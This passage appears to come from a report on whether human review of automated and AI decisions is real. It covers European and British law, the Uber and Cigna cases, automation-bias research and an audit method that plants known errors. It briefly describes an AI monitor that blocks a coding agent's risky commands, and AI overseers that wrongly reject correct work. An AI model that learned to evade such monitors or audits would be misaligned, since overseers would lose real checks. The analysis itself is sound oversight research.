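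A&O Shearman's *CJEU rules that a credit score constitutes automated decision-making under the GDPR* explains that the judges read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can breach it even if nobody has objected to the decision. They left the referring German court to decide whether a provision of German law authorised the scoring.

### What Uber could not show

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in three linked cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. One concerned four Uber drivers, three in Britain and one in Portugal, whose accounts the company had deactivated. Uber argued that people had reviewed its algorithms' decisions. The lower court had accepted this, but Turner (2023) reports that the appeal judges found that the reviews were little more than "a purely symbolic act" and that the decisions were therefore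 solely automated.

Uber provided little evidence about its staff. Its Risk team was supposed to deal with drivers after the initial warning and temporary block. But WageIndicator's *April 2023* records that there were no examples or figures for cases in which the team had then contacted a driver and used the conversation to decide whether to close the account permanently.

This gap is much stronger evidence than a minister's absence from an Australian courtroom. If Uber's staff had regularly spoken to drivers before dismissing them, the company could easily have found a few messages, call records or notes. A reviewer could in principle have studied a driver's trips closely without contacting him, but she would have missed whatever he could have told her, such as an innocent reason for a pattern that looked like fraud.

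The ruling covered more than dismissals. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Netherlands* lists other decisions by the platforms that met the test, including assigning rides, setting prices, rating drivers and calculating "fraud probability scores". According to WageIndicator, drivers in the Ola case had asked for information about the fraud score, an "earning profile" and the allocation of journeys.

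Drivers subject to automated decisions are entitled to learn how the system makes those decisions. The drivers' union ADCU explains in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties* that Uber had to disclose the factors behind drivers' dismissals and their relative weight. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) notes that the judges did not accept trade secrets as a reason to withhold information relevant to explaining the decisions. In October 2023 a court found that Uber had not complied and ordered it to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay.

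### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

In Britain, whether a decision counts as solely automated now depends by statute on the quality of the human review. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the British version of Article 22 with four new articles, which came fully into force on 5 February 2026. A decision is now solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Parliament did not define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, such as an automated assessment of a person's reliability. With Parliament's approval, a minister can make regulations declaring that human involvement in a particular type of case is or is not meaningful. If regulations declared it meaningful, a court might have to accept that even in a case where the reviewer had read nothing.

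Under the Act, an organisation can usually automate a significant decision if it tells the person about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data. A British employer therefore has less reason to pretend that somebody reviewed each case than it would if automated decisions were prohibited.

But the person who intervenes after a complaint may also approve the result without thinking. The Act does not call this intervention "meaningful". It does use the word in an exception for the police, who can withhold the safeguards for reasons such as national security if they promptly reconsider the decision with meaningful human involvement. The test for the intelligence services is much weaker. The rules on entirely automated processing do not apply to their decisions if a human has an opportunity to accept,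 reject or influence them, which would include cases where the officer never used that opportunity.

The ICO's latest draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), names five criteria for meaningful involvement. Three describe the reviewer's position. She should be able to influence the outcome, have the discretion and authority to alter the decision, and have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. The other two describe the review itself. She should assess the decision early enough to affect the outcome, and take account of the relevant data and factors behind it.

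The reviewer should apply these criteria to every decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because some people would get no review. Designing the system or entering the data does not count as reviewing its decisions. The ICO also tells organisations to record how the human was involved.

An organisation can prove the three criteria about the reviewer's position with a job description and a training certificate. It is harder to prove that the reviewer assessed a particular case. In the ICO's own example, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a manager issues a warning "following a review of that data". The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement, but the example mentions no evidence that would show the manager had reviewed the data.

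The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most employers thought their recruitment software only supported decisions, because managers looked at candidates' scores and chose whom to take forward. The evidence indicated that the software was often making the decisions in practice. In one case study, a manager can see every candidate's answers and a red, amber or green score. She concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red candidates' rejections as solely automated, even though the manager may have carefully considered everyone she accepted.

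A company-wide average would hide this. Suppose a manager spends ten minutes on each of 50 green candidates, two minutes on each of 100 amber ones and three seconds on each of 350 red ones (invented figures). Her average is almost a minute and a half per candidate, although seven in ten got three seconds. An auditor would have to look at the rejections separately.

These criteria are not yet settled because the guidance was still a draft in August 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). The guidance will inform a statutory code that courts will have to take into account in relevant cases.

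### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

The EU AI Act applies its main oversight rules to "high-risk" systems. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), these include certain systems for hiring, credit scoring and public administration. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the company supplying such a system must enable its customers' overseers to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for malfunctions, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The supplier must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

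Awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement, since an overseer may understand the bias and still approve whatever appears on her screen at the end of a long shift. The supplier could still have done everything Article 14 requires, because its duty is to make oversight possible, and it cannot make a customer's employee read what she approves.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of the customer, which the Act calls the deployer. The deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. It must also follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system and tell people when it uses the system to make or help make decisions about them. If the instructions require the overseer to examine each output before approving it, a deployer that lets her skip this may be breaking the rules even if she is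 fully qualified.

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, which includes matching faces on camera footage against a database. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it. If each would wrongly confirm one false match in five and their errors were independent, both would confirm only one in 25, but the same blurred image could easily mislead them both. The law also allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do great harm, if the second check is disproportionate under EU or national law.

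As of December 2026, none of these duties in Articles 14 and 26 applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring. In July, the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

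Older systems may be exempt for longer. For example, if a private employer starts using a hiring tool in November 2027, these duties will apply only if the tool's design later changes significantly. Suppliers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

Some weaker duties already apply. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces a revised article that requires organisations to support their staff's understanding of AI, but not to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. DLA Piper's *Deployer obligations under the AI Act* describes transparency rules, such as those on labelling deepfakes, that have little to do with how carefully anyone reviews a decision. For now, Article 22 of the GDPR remains the more important rule for someone in the EU who suspects that nobody considered their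 case. A separate proposal would have weakened Article 22, but the campaign group EDRi reports in *The Digital Omnibus* that a draft compromise between member states left that proposal out.

### Proof, records and time

| Rules | Who has to show that review was real | Records | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 22 of the GDPR | In practice, the organisation | Article 22 prescribes no record of each review | Authority and competence, according to regulators |
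| UK Act and draft guidance | The Act does not say; the ICO looks to the organisation | A note of how the human was involved, under the guidance | Authority, training and attention to the relevant data |
| EU AI Act, once it applies | Articles 14 and 26 do not say | System logs, for at least six months | Competence, training, authority and support |
| Australian judicial review | The challenger | No general duty to log reading time | Enough time and an active intellectual process |

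The burden of proof makes a large difference when there are few records. Chetcuti lost at his first Australian trial because he could not prove when the Minister had started reading. The drivers won their appeal against Uber, which had little evidence that its staff had really reviewed the dismissals. The GDPR also requires an organisation to be able to demonstrate that it complies, which is reasonable because a rejected applicant cannot see what happened inside the company.

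Suppose an employer's managers thought through 700 of 1,000 rejections and rubber-stamped the other 300, but the employer has no record of how it reviewed any of them. If the applicants have to prove neglect, most of the 300 with valid claims will probably lose. If the employer has to prove review, it may also lose the 700 cases its managers did think through. Treating a reviewed decision as unreviewed is the less serious mistake under the British rules, because the employer can put it right by offering the safeguards for automated decisions, and could have avoided it by keeping notes.

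IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns companies that an organisational chart does not prove oversight. It recommends recording who the reviewer is, what she may decide, what should make her intervene, how she escalates a problem and what happens when the system behaves abnormally. These records would show that the company had a working procedure, but a reviewer could follow it without thinking about ordinary cases that raise no alarm.

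The AI Act's logs have a similar limit, because they may record what the system did but not what its overseer read. The rules are better for remote biometric identification. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires those systems to be able to record when each use started and ended and who verified the results. Such records resemble the timeline used to overturn the Australian visa cancellations, although the length of a session shows only the maximum time anyone could have spent checking a match. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short. A job applicant who learns after seven months that software rejected her may find that the employer has already deleted the logs.

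These rules refer throughout to authority and competence, but none sets a minimum time for review. The ICO is concerned with *when* the reviewer acts, and LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's public sector, calls for review that is "timely, meaningful, and competent". A fixed minimum would be crude, since some cases take seconds and others take days. But if an organisation gives a qualified manager one afternoon to review 500 applications, she cannot use her qualifications. The "necessary support" in Article 26 should include enough time, and the ICO could say so expressly before it finishes its guidance.

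The rules also leave open whether a reviewer should form her own view before seeing the system's recommendation. Colombia's Constitutional Court treated that order as important in the case of the judge who had used ChatGPT. Under the British guidance, a hiring manager can see the red score before she opens the application, provided she reviews the application before rejecting the candidate. If she then agrees with the score, an auditor has no earlier opinion of hers to compare with her decision.

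## How people behave when they review AI output

Programmers who work with AI agents may approve or reject dozens of actions a day, and the software can count these decisions. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed.

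An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, calls the problem "approval fatigue", meaning that people stop paying close attention after enough clicking. As with the Utah search warrants, a high approval rate does not prove inattention, since most of an agent's commands are harmless. The contrast with plans suggests inattention, but a user may reject a safe plan because she wants something different. The approval rate also leaves out the least patient users, since a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the requests.

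Anthropic also tested whether people would notice a bad request. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that somebody was evaluating them, but not on what. They rejected the dangerous command 13.6% of the time. Auto mode, in which a second AI system checks each action and blocks risky ones, stopped 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's counts imply this breakdown:

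| | Tester rejected the command | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 |

As the bottom row shows, the testers stopped six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode let through, about 5%. They stopped about 15% of the commands that auto mode also blocked. The testers and auto mode tended to miss the same commands, so using both would have cut the misses only from 116 to 110.

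Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The drop is consistent with fatigue, but each session contained only one such command, so the figures compare different people. The testers may have been careless because they were not working on their own projects, or unusually careful because they knew someone was evaluating them. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was making auto mode the default for most of its plans. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

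### Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on a labelling task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI. Reviewers are therefore more likely to approve AI output if approval takes one click but rejection requires a written reason.

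Expertise helps people catch AI errors, but even experts miss many of them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. The researchers invented the suggestions and chose how many would be wrong, so these figures do not carry over directly to a hospital.

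The gap between those figures also combines two effects, the improvement from correct advice and the errors from wrong advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated study of 223 health professionals that separated the two. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, while wrong advice made them significantly less accurate than they were with no advice.

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), by contrast, people discounted correct advice significantly more often than they accepted incorrect advice. This was true both of people at the US Military Academy at West Point and of members of the public. Participants made an identification, saw a recommendation that might contradict it and could then change their answer. The rate of switching to wrong advice was 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other.

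A trial with real patients also found no sign that doctors had adopted an AI system's views wholesale. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help with those of doctors who did not. A statistical classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This does not rule out copying, which would leave little trace if the chatbot usually wrote what a doctor would have written anyway. The doctors may also have ignored the chatbot.

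### Explanations, training and answering first

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment in which explanations from an AI system made people more likely to accept its recommendation, whether the recommendation was right or wrong. The explanations improved accuracy no more than showing the AI's answer and its confidence did.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research which found that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make the answer easy to check. For example, when a system rejects an insurance claim and points to the clause that excludes it, the reviewer can read the clause. She has much less to go on when the system writes a fluent paragraph about why a job candidate lacks leadership. Explanations can serve other purposes too. In an experiment on parole decisions, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*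 (2026) found that explanations about fairness made people's decisions fairer.

The EU AI Act will require suppliers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. The International AI Safety Report lists a related measure, helping users form accurate expectations of a system, only as a potential remedy. Some evidence suggests that professional training may reduce automation bias. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, the odds of automation bias were about 90% lower among those with more training. With so few residents, the true effect could be much smaller, and they read written case descriptions without images.

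Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer has better support, and *Trusting the Tool* lists it among the methods that reduce over-reliance. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work with AI, describes a measure of automation bias that counts how often people abandon a right answer for the system's wrong one. This measure requires a record of each person's first answer. The West Point experiment collected first answers, and its results suggest that committing to an answer may make people keep it when they are wrong and the AI is right. The results could equally mean that participants distrusted the AI from the start.

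The evidence on how time affects review is more mixed than the Australian visa cases might suggest. *Stuck on Suggestions* notes that studies disagree about whether time pressure increases automation bias, and that the effect may depend on the task. Giving reviewers more time may therefore not make them more independent.

### Job seekers in Poland and domestic violence in Spain

Governments relied on people to review automated scores well before chatbots. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could get. GISWatch, a civil-society publication on digital rights, reports that staff interviewed each person at a computer and the software scored every entry from 0 to 8. According to HIIG, a Berlin research institute, 2% of people were placed in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third, and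 the rules made it hard to change a person's profile.

Under such rules, a low override rate would be weak evidence that the staff agreed with the software. It could also miss some of their influence, because a clerk who wanted a different profile might have got it by choosing a different answer, without overriding anything. The question about the main obstacle to finding work, for example, had 22 possible answers. The government withdrew the system after Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled, on procedural grounds, that it breached data-protection standards.

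Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again, and the score affects how much protection she gets. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* reports that officers could raise the score by hand, but a 2014 study found that they kept the automatic result in 95% of cases. If officers could not lower a score, keeping one they thought was too high did not mean they agreed with it.

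*The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by the algorithm-auditing organisation Eticas, treats the 95% as a sign that the police were handing their judgment over to the software. It also cites a suggestion that officers question the score less when they have more work. At one point the audit gives the figure as 95% of *officers*, but it is a share of scores. That share could mean that a few officers made nearly all the changes or that every officer changed one score in 20, and an auditor would respond differently in each case.

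Outsiders could not tell whether the officers were right to keep VioGén's scores. A New York Times investigation, republished by The Star as *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), found that the government had not released comprehensive data on how well VioGén worked and had refused to open the algorithm to an outside audit.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In the autumn of 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland with persistent bone pain, had a $350 blood test that confirmed he lacked vitamin D. A doctor at the health insurer Cigna signed a letter refusing to pay for the test on the grounds that it was not "medically necessary". ProPublica and The Capitol Forum later obtained internal records showing that the same doctor had rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022.

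Cigna's PxDx software compared each procedure with a list of diagnoses that justified it and sent the mismatches to the company's doctors. According to the records, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said, adding that 50 claims took ten seconds.

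Cigna (2023) replied that PxDx was simple code-matching software that helped it pay doctors faster and covered only about 50 low-cost procedures. It said the check took place after treatment, so nobody went without care, and most patients owed nothing extra if a claim was denied. On its website, Cigna adds that it automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks this way, but this figure measures the software's decisions rather than the doctors'. In its public replies, Cigna does not say how often a doctor looked at a mismatch and decided to pay the claim anyway.

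Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd dismissed their claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified the terms in their plans that entitled them to payment. But he let three of the six patients argue that Cigna had breached its duty to plan members. Their plans said a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and Drozd held that Cigna could not read this as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". Because he was ruling on a motion to dismiss, he had to assume the patients' account was true.

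In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx was an "algorithm". In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), it called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial.

The two sides still dispute how carefully the doctors reviewed the claims. One of the three patients dropped out on 12 August 2026 through a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Later that month, the two sides proposed in their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) to argue between October 2026 and March 2027 over whether the case could go ahead as a class action. The judge had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

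Cigna's best defense is that a doctor may need only a moment to see that a code is not on the list. That would be enough if the list settled whether a test was necessary, but in van Terheyden's case it did not. Another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden had no earlier record of a deficiency, although the test was meant to find out whether he had one. Seven months after the test, an independent doctor read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. One case does not establish an error rate, but few patients would have got that far, since Cigna estimated that only 5% would appeal.

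### What a high agreement rate can hide

Suppose two offices each review 1,000 yes-or-no answers from an AI system and change 50 of them, giving both an agreement rate of 95%. In the first office, the system made 50 mistakes and the staff corrected them all. In the second, it made 200 mistakes and the staff changed 50 answers at random. On average, they would correct 10 wrong answers and make 40 right ones wrong, leaving 770 right answers, compared with 800 before the review.

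Researchers use agreement as a measure too. The parole experiment measured automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI, though it also reported their accuracy. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* argues that a test has to measure both whether people catch errors and whether they leave correct output alone. For yes-or-no answers, a reviewer improves on the system only if

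*share of answers that are wrong × share of those she corrects > share that are right × share of those she spoils*

If a system is right 80% of the time, a reviewer improves its accuracy only if she is more than four times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. If it is right 99% of the time, she has to be more than 99 times as likely. So a reviewer who improves a mediocre system can make a better one worse, even if she works just as carefully.

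This fits the best-known summary of the research, a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone. Working together tended to improve results when people were better at the task than the AI, and to worsen them when the AI was better. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment in which Green and Chen gave people pretrial case files with or without a computer's risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in those decisions.

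Newer medical results are mixed. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4, a 2023 language model, did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well by itself. A later trial found a modest improvement, and other work suggests larger gains when doctors are trained in AI or work through the diagnosis with the model. The doctors in the first study may have lost accuracy by trusting their own judgment too much, whereas most rules on human oversight try to prevent people from trusting AI too much.

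The formula treats every mistake as equally bad, which is often wrong. If Anthropic's testers had rejected 3% of harmless commands, the rate at which ordinary users reject requests in general, they would have been about four and a half times as likely to reject a dangerous command as a harmless one. If every mistake counted equally, their review would be worthwhile only when nearly one command in five was dangerous. But wrongly refusing a harmless command wastes a minute, while wrongly approving a dangerous one can destroy a database, so even poor review may be worth having where nothing better is available.

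### When an overseer may defer

If a system is more accurate than its overseer, requiring her to use her own judgment can hurt the people she is supposed to protect. A radiologist who insists on her own reading may miss a tumour that the software found. Doctors rely on laboratory results without repeating the tests, and Australian courts let ministers rely on accurate summaries. On this view, an overseer who nearly always agrees with a good system is doing her job.

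Others would accept some loss of accuracy in return for a person's own judgment. One reason is that someone facing prison or the loss of a home may be entitled to have the person with legal authority consider the case. Another is that a system with high average accuracy can still do badly on a group of cases, and an overseer who has stopped checking will not find them. Some decisions also have no correct answer to measure accuracy against. A parole board that defers to a risk score has an estimate of whether a prisoner will reoffend, but it has not decided how much risk justifies keeping him in prison, which is a question of values.

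The two positions are closer than they seem if an overseer must have reasons for deferring. She has good reasons if she knows how accurate the system is in a given type of case, checks that the case before her is of that type, and looks for any important information the system lacked. She should also be able to say what would make her disagree. She can learn the accuracy once for each system and do the rest fairly quickly for each case. This resembles the rule that an official may follow a policy as long as she is ready to depart from it in a proper case.

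A 99% agreement rate can meet this standard, and so can a short review. If the reported 1.2 seconds is right, Cigna's doctors did not meet it, because they had no time to look for anything the codes left out. Spanish officers could have met it only if they had better evidence of VioGén's accuracy than the government gave the public. A programmer who reads the test results and switches on auto mode has arguably exercised more judgment than one who approves 50 requests without reading them, and she is also open about having delegated the job.

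That kind of openness is not always possible. A programmer can delegate the checking of her own commands, but a judge cannot let software decide whether to issue a warrant just because it makes fewer mistakes. Where the law requires a person to decide, that person can defensibly defer to software, with good reason, on questions of fact where its error rate has been measured, such as whether two fingerprints match. Deference is much harder to defend on the question of what should follow from the match. If a careful judge using the software makes 20 more errors per 1,000 cases than the software would alone, a legislature that still wants a judge should be willing to say that it accepts those extra errors.

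## An audit of human oversight built on the courts' tests

A court usually has to work out how one person reached one decision, long after the event. An auditor checking the people who oversee an AI system has an advantage, because she can compare thousands of decisions and test the overseers by mixing deliberately wrong outputs with the real ones. The evidence courts use is still a good guide to what she should measure.

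### From evidence to measurements

| Evidence in court | Measurement in an audit | What it can reveal | What it misses | How to fake it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43 minutes for two visa files | Share of reviews shorter than a minimum reading time | Reviews too quick for anyone to have read the papers | Slow reviews by someone who was not thinking | Leave the case open over lunch |
| Papers that a minister had no time to read | Share of reviews in which the overseer opened the underlying file | Approvals based only on the AI's summary | Files that someone opened but did not read | Click through every document |
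| An award copied from older awards | Overlap between the overseer's reasons and the AI's text on disputed points | Reasons that add nothing to the AI's | Whether she weighed the AI's reasons before adopting them | Have a chatbot reword the text |
| A clause from the wrong contract | Share of known AI errors that survive review | Approvals by someone who did not check that point | Neglect in cases where the AI was right | Fix only the obvious slips |
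| One analysis for two different smugglers | Similarity of reasons in cases with different facts | Reasoning that ignores the person concerned | Tailored reasons that the AI wrote | Have the AI add personal details |
| A judge who departed from the text he copied | Override rate, compared with the rate a careful overseer would produce | Runs of approvals too long to be plausible | Whether the overrides were right | Reject a few outputs at random |

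The judges in *Carrascalao* had to estimate from the size of the files how long the Minister needed to consider them. An auditor can time several competent people as they decide sample cases without the AI system, and use the fastest time that produced correct answers as a benchmark. A shorter review justifies examining the case but does not prove neglect, because an overseer can have good grounds for trusting the system on routine matters.

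Opening the right document may matter more than how long a reviewer spends. In *Counting the Bandages*, an experiment published in 2026, an AI model reviewed drafts that sometimes contained one wrong financial figure, and it could look up a limited number of lines in the companies' accounts. With a single lookup, it caught only a third of the wrong figures. But in one set of trials, it corrected the figure in all 20 reviews where it had looked at a line that exposed the error. People may do worse, since a tired person can read a contradiction without noticing it.

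The two measurements of wording are the weakest, because a chatbot can defeat both in seconds. Errors that survive review are much better evidence, but they are available only when the AI made a mistake and somebody later found it. An auditor who relies on lucky finds, like the chatbot's stray line in the Esquel judgment, will miss most neglect.

She should also measure refusals and approvals separately, because reviewers may examine one group and rubber-stamp the other, as the ICO found in recruitment.

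### What a run of approvals proves

To interpret an override rate, an auditor has to compare it with the rate a careful overseer would produce. Suppose the system errs in a share *e* of its outputs. A diligent overseer catches a share *d* of the errors and wrongly rejects a share *f* of the sound outputs. Her expected override rate is

*e × d + (1 − e) × f*

If the system errs 5% of the time and a reviewer catches 60% of the errors and rejects 1% of the sound outputs, she will override 3.95% of all outputs. Her chance of approving 100 in a row is then 0.9605¹⁰⁰, or about 1.8%, so an auditor who finds such a run has good reason to investigate.

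Now suppose the system errs only 0.5% of the time, and the overseer still catches 60% of the errors but rejects only 0.2% of the sound outputs. Her expected override rate is about 0.5%, and the chance of 100 straight approvals is about 61%. If one overseer in ten approves everything unread, then by the odds formula, the probability that an overseer with 100 straight approvals is one of them is 86% with the first system and about 15% with the second. When the AI is more accurate, a run of approvals is therefore weaker evidence that the overseer isn't reading the outputs.

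Real systems can fall between these examples. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites research in which AI-written clinical summaries contained hallucinations in 1.47% of cases and omissions in 3.45%. If we count only the hallucinations, a doctor who caught 60% of them and wrongly rejected 0.5% of the sound summaries would have about a 25% chance of approving 100 summaries in a row.

In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a framework for overseeing AI in software security, Ghanem (2026) writes that an operator who never overrides a system with a known error rate "is not reviewing, whatever the process document says". That is nearly right over a long enough period. With the first system above, a careful overseer would have less than a 5% chance of approving 75 outputs in a row. With the second, the chance falls that low only after about 600 outputs. Both figures assume that errors occur independently. If errors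 come in bursts, perhaps after a software update, long runs without any will be more common.

An override rate in the expected range proves even less, because an overseer can reach it by rejecting outputs at random. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) therefore recommends that auditors combine rejection rates, reasons and review times with a close reading of individual cases.

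### Planting errors, as airports do

The auditor can avoid much of this guesswork by planting known errors. Airports have long tested screeners this way, because real bombs are so rare in passengers' bags that a screener's record of finding them shows almost nothing about the screener's skill.

Their method is called threat image projection. While a screener inspects real bags, the system occasionally adds a recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a bag. If she suspects a weapon, she presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it had added one. If it had, she examines the bag again without the fake, since it could also contain a real weapon. If it had not, staff search the bag. Her hit rate is the share of added images she finds, and EU rules require extra training for screeners whose rate falls below a threshold.

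The largest test of the method is Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues' *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. They analysed about 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners at a European airport had seen over four years, in roughly 2.9% of bags. They wanted to know how many images it takes to tell good screeners from bad ones, and used a measure called reliability. It is the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from real differences between them, with luck accounting for the rest. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long should have a reliability of

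*k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)*

In the first six months, 93 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a preliminary assessment. If someone could lose her job over a score, psychologists recommend at least 0.8 and ideally 0.9. By the formula, reaching 0.9 would take about 357 images, nearly four times as many. By the last six months, hit rates had risen so far that screeners' scores differed little, so reaching 0.9 would have taken 728 images, more than any screener saw in that period.

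The scores also predicted how well screeners caught real weapons. When the airport sent people through its checkpoints with hidden weapons, screeners caught them 79% of the time on average. A screener whose hit rate on planted images was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% better odds of catching them. Screeners still found planted images more often than real weapons, so a 90% hit rate on planted images does not mean that a screener would catch 90% of smugglers.

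Few offices could plant hundreds of errors per person. Suppose an auditor plants 20 and an overseer catches six, or 30%. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 12% to 54%, so her true catch rate could be anywhere from about one in eight to slightly more than half. If a whole department caught 60 of 200, the rate would still be 30%, but the interval would narrow to about 24–37%. A few planted errors per person can therefore reveal a problem in a department without showing which employee is responsible.

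### Making a planted error fair and safe

People are more likely to disagree about whether a benefits decision is wrong than about whether an object is a gun. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for checking AI judgments in science, starts by establishing the right answer independently and keeping a verified copy. The tester then introduces one known error. An auditor can do this with closed cases by changing the AI's recommendation or one of the facts it relies on.

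Someone else should then check that the error is real. For *Tampered ML* (2026), a test of whether AI models notice flaws in experiments, reviewers compared the original and altered designs side by side without knowing which was which. They chose the sounder design, then learned what the intended flaw was and judged whether it was valid, ambiguous or invalid. An auditor who skips this step may fault an overseer for approving something defensible.

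The errors should also include missing information. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested whether several AI systems could find them. The best system caught 71 and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions. This doesn't show that people share the weakness, but an overseer who reads only the AI's summary will find it hard to notice what the summary leaves out.

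The test should also include sound cases, because otherwise an overseer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. In another 2026 experiment, *Beyond Accuracy: How Procedural Traces Shift the Decision Criterion of LLM Overseers*, AI overseers confidently rejected correct work when they saw elaborate records of how the task had been done, and scoring by accuracy alone hid the problem.

Lack of realism is the most common weakness of the planted images used at airports. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports ratings of 600 planted images by 51 screeners. About a third of the images looked wrong. A weapon might appear to pass through the heel of a shoe, or lie on top of a small purse where no terrorist would put it. The problem affected 65% of the images projected onto loose items in trays and 8% of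 those projected onto bags. Screeners may learn to look for these faults instead of weapons. Reviewers could spot a planted benefits case just as easily, from a reference number out of sequence or a claimant whom nobody can telephone.

The auditor must also ensure that a planted error never takes effect. Missing a fake gun on an X-ray screen harms nobody, but missing a planted error in a benefits case could stop a family's rent money. Using copies of closed cases under invented names helps. The software should block any letter or payment from a test case, and a second person should check that every planted case has been removed by comparing the two counts. If an auditor alters a live case instead, somebody must review the true version afresh, as the screener does with the bag.

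Telling overseers immediately whether a suspicious case was a test can lead them to dismiss real problems. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who encounter threats only as planted images may assume a bag is safe once the system reports that it contains no planted image. In an office, the auditor could reveal the test cases at the end of the week, after overseers have handled each suspicious case as if it were real.

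Staff can also learn to recognise the planted items. Hit rates at the airport rose over the four years, and the researchers could not separate better skills from growing familiarity with the images, although the airport replaced at least 10% of them each year. Ghanem recommends keeping test sets confidential and rotating them. Auditors should also vary the timing, because tests planted only early in a shift will overstate performance. Research described by CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for aviation security, found that screeners under a high workload detected fewer planted items after only ten minutes, and that the decline sped up as the shift went on.

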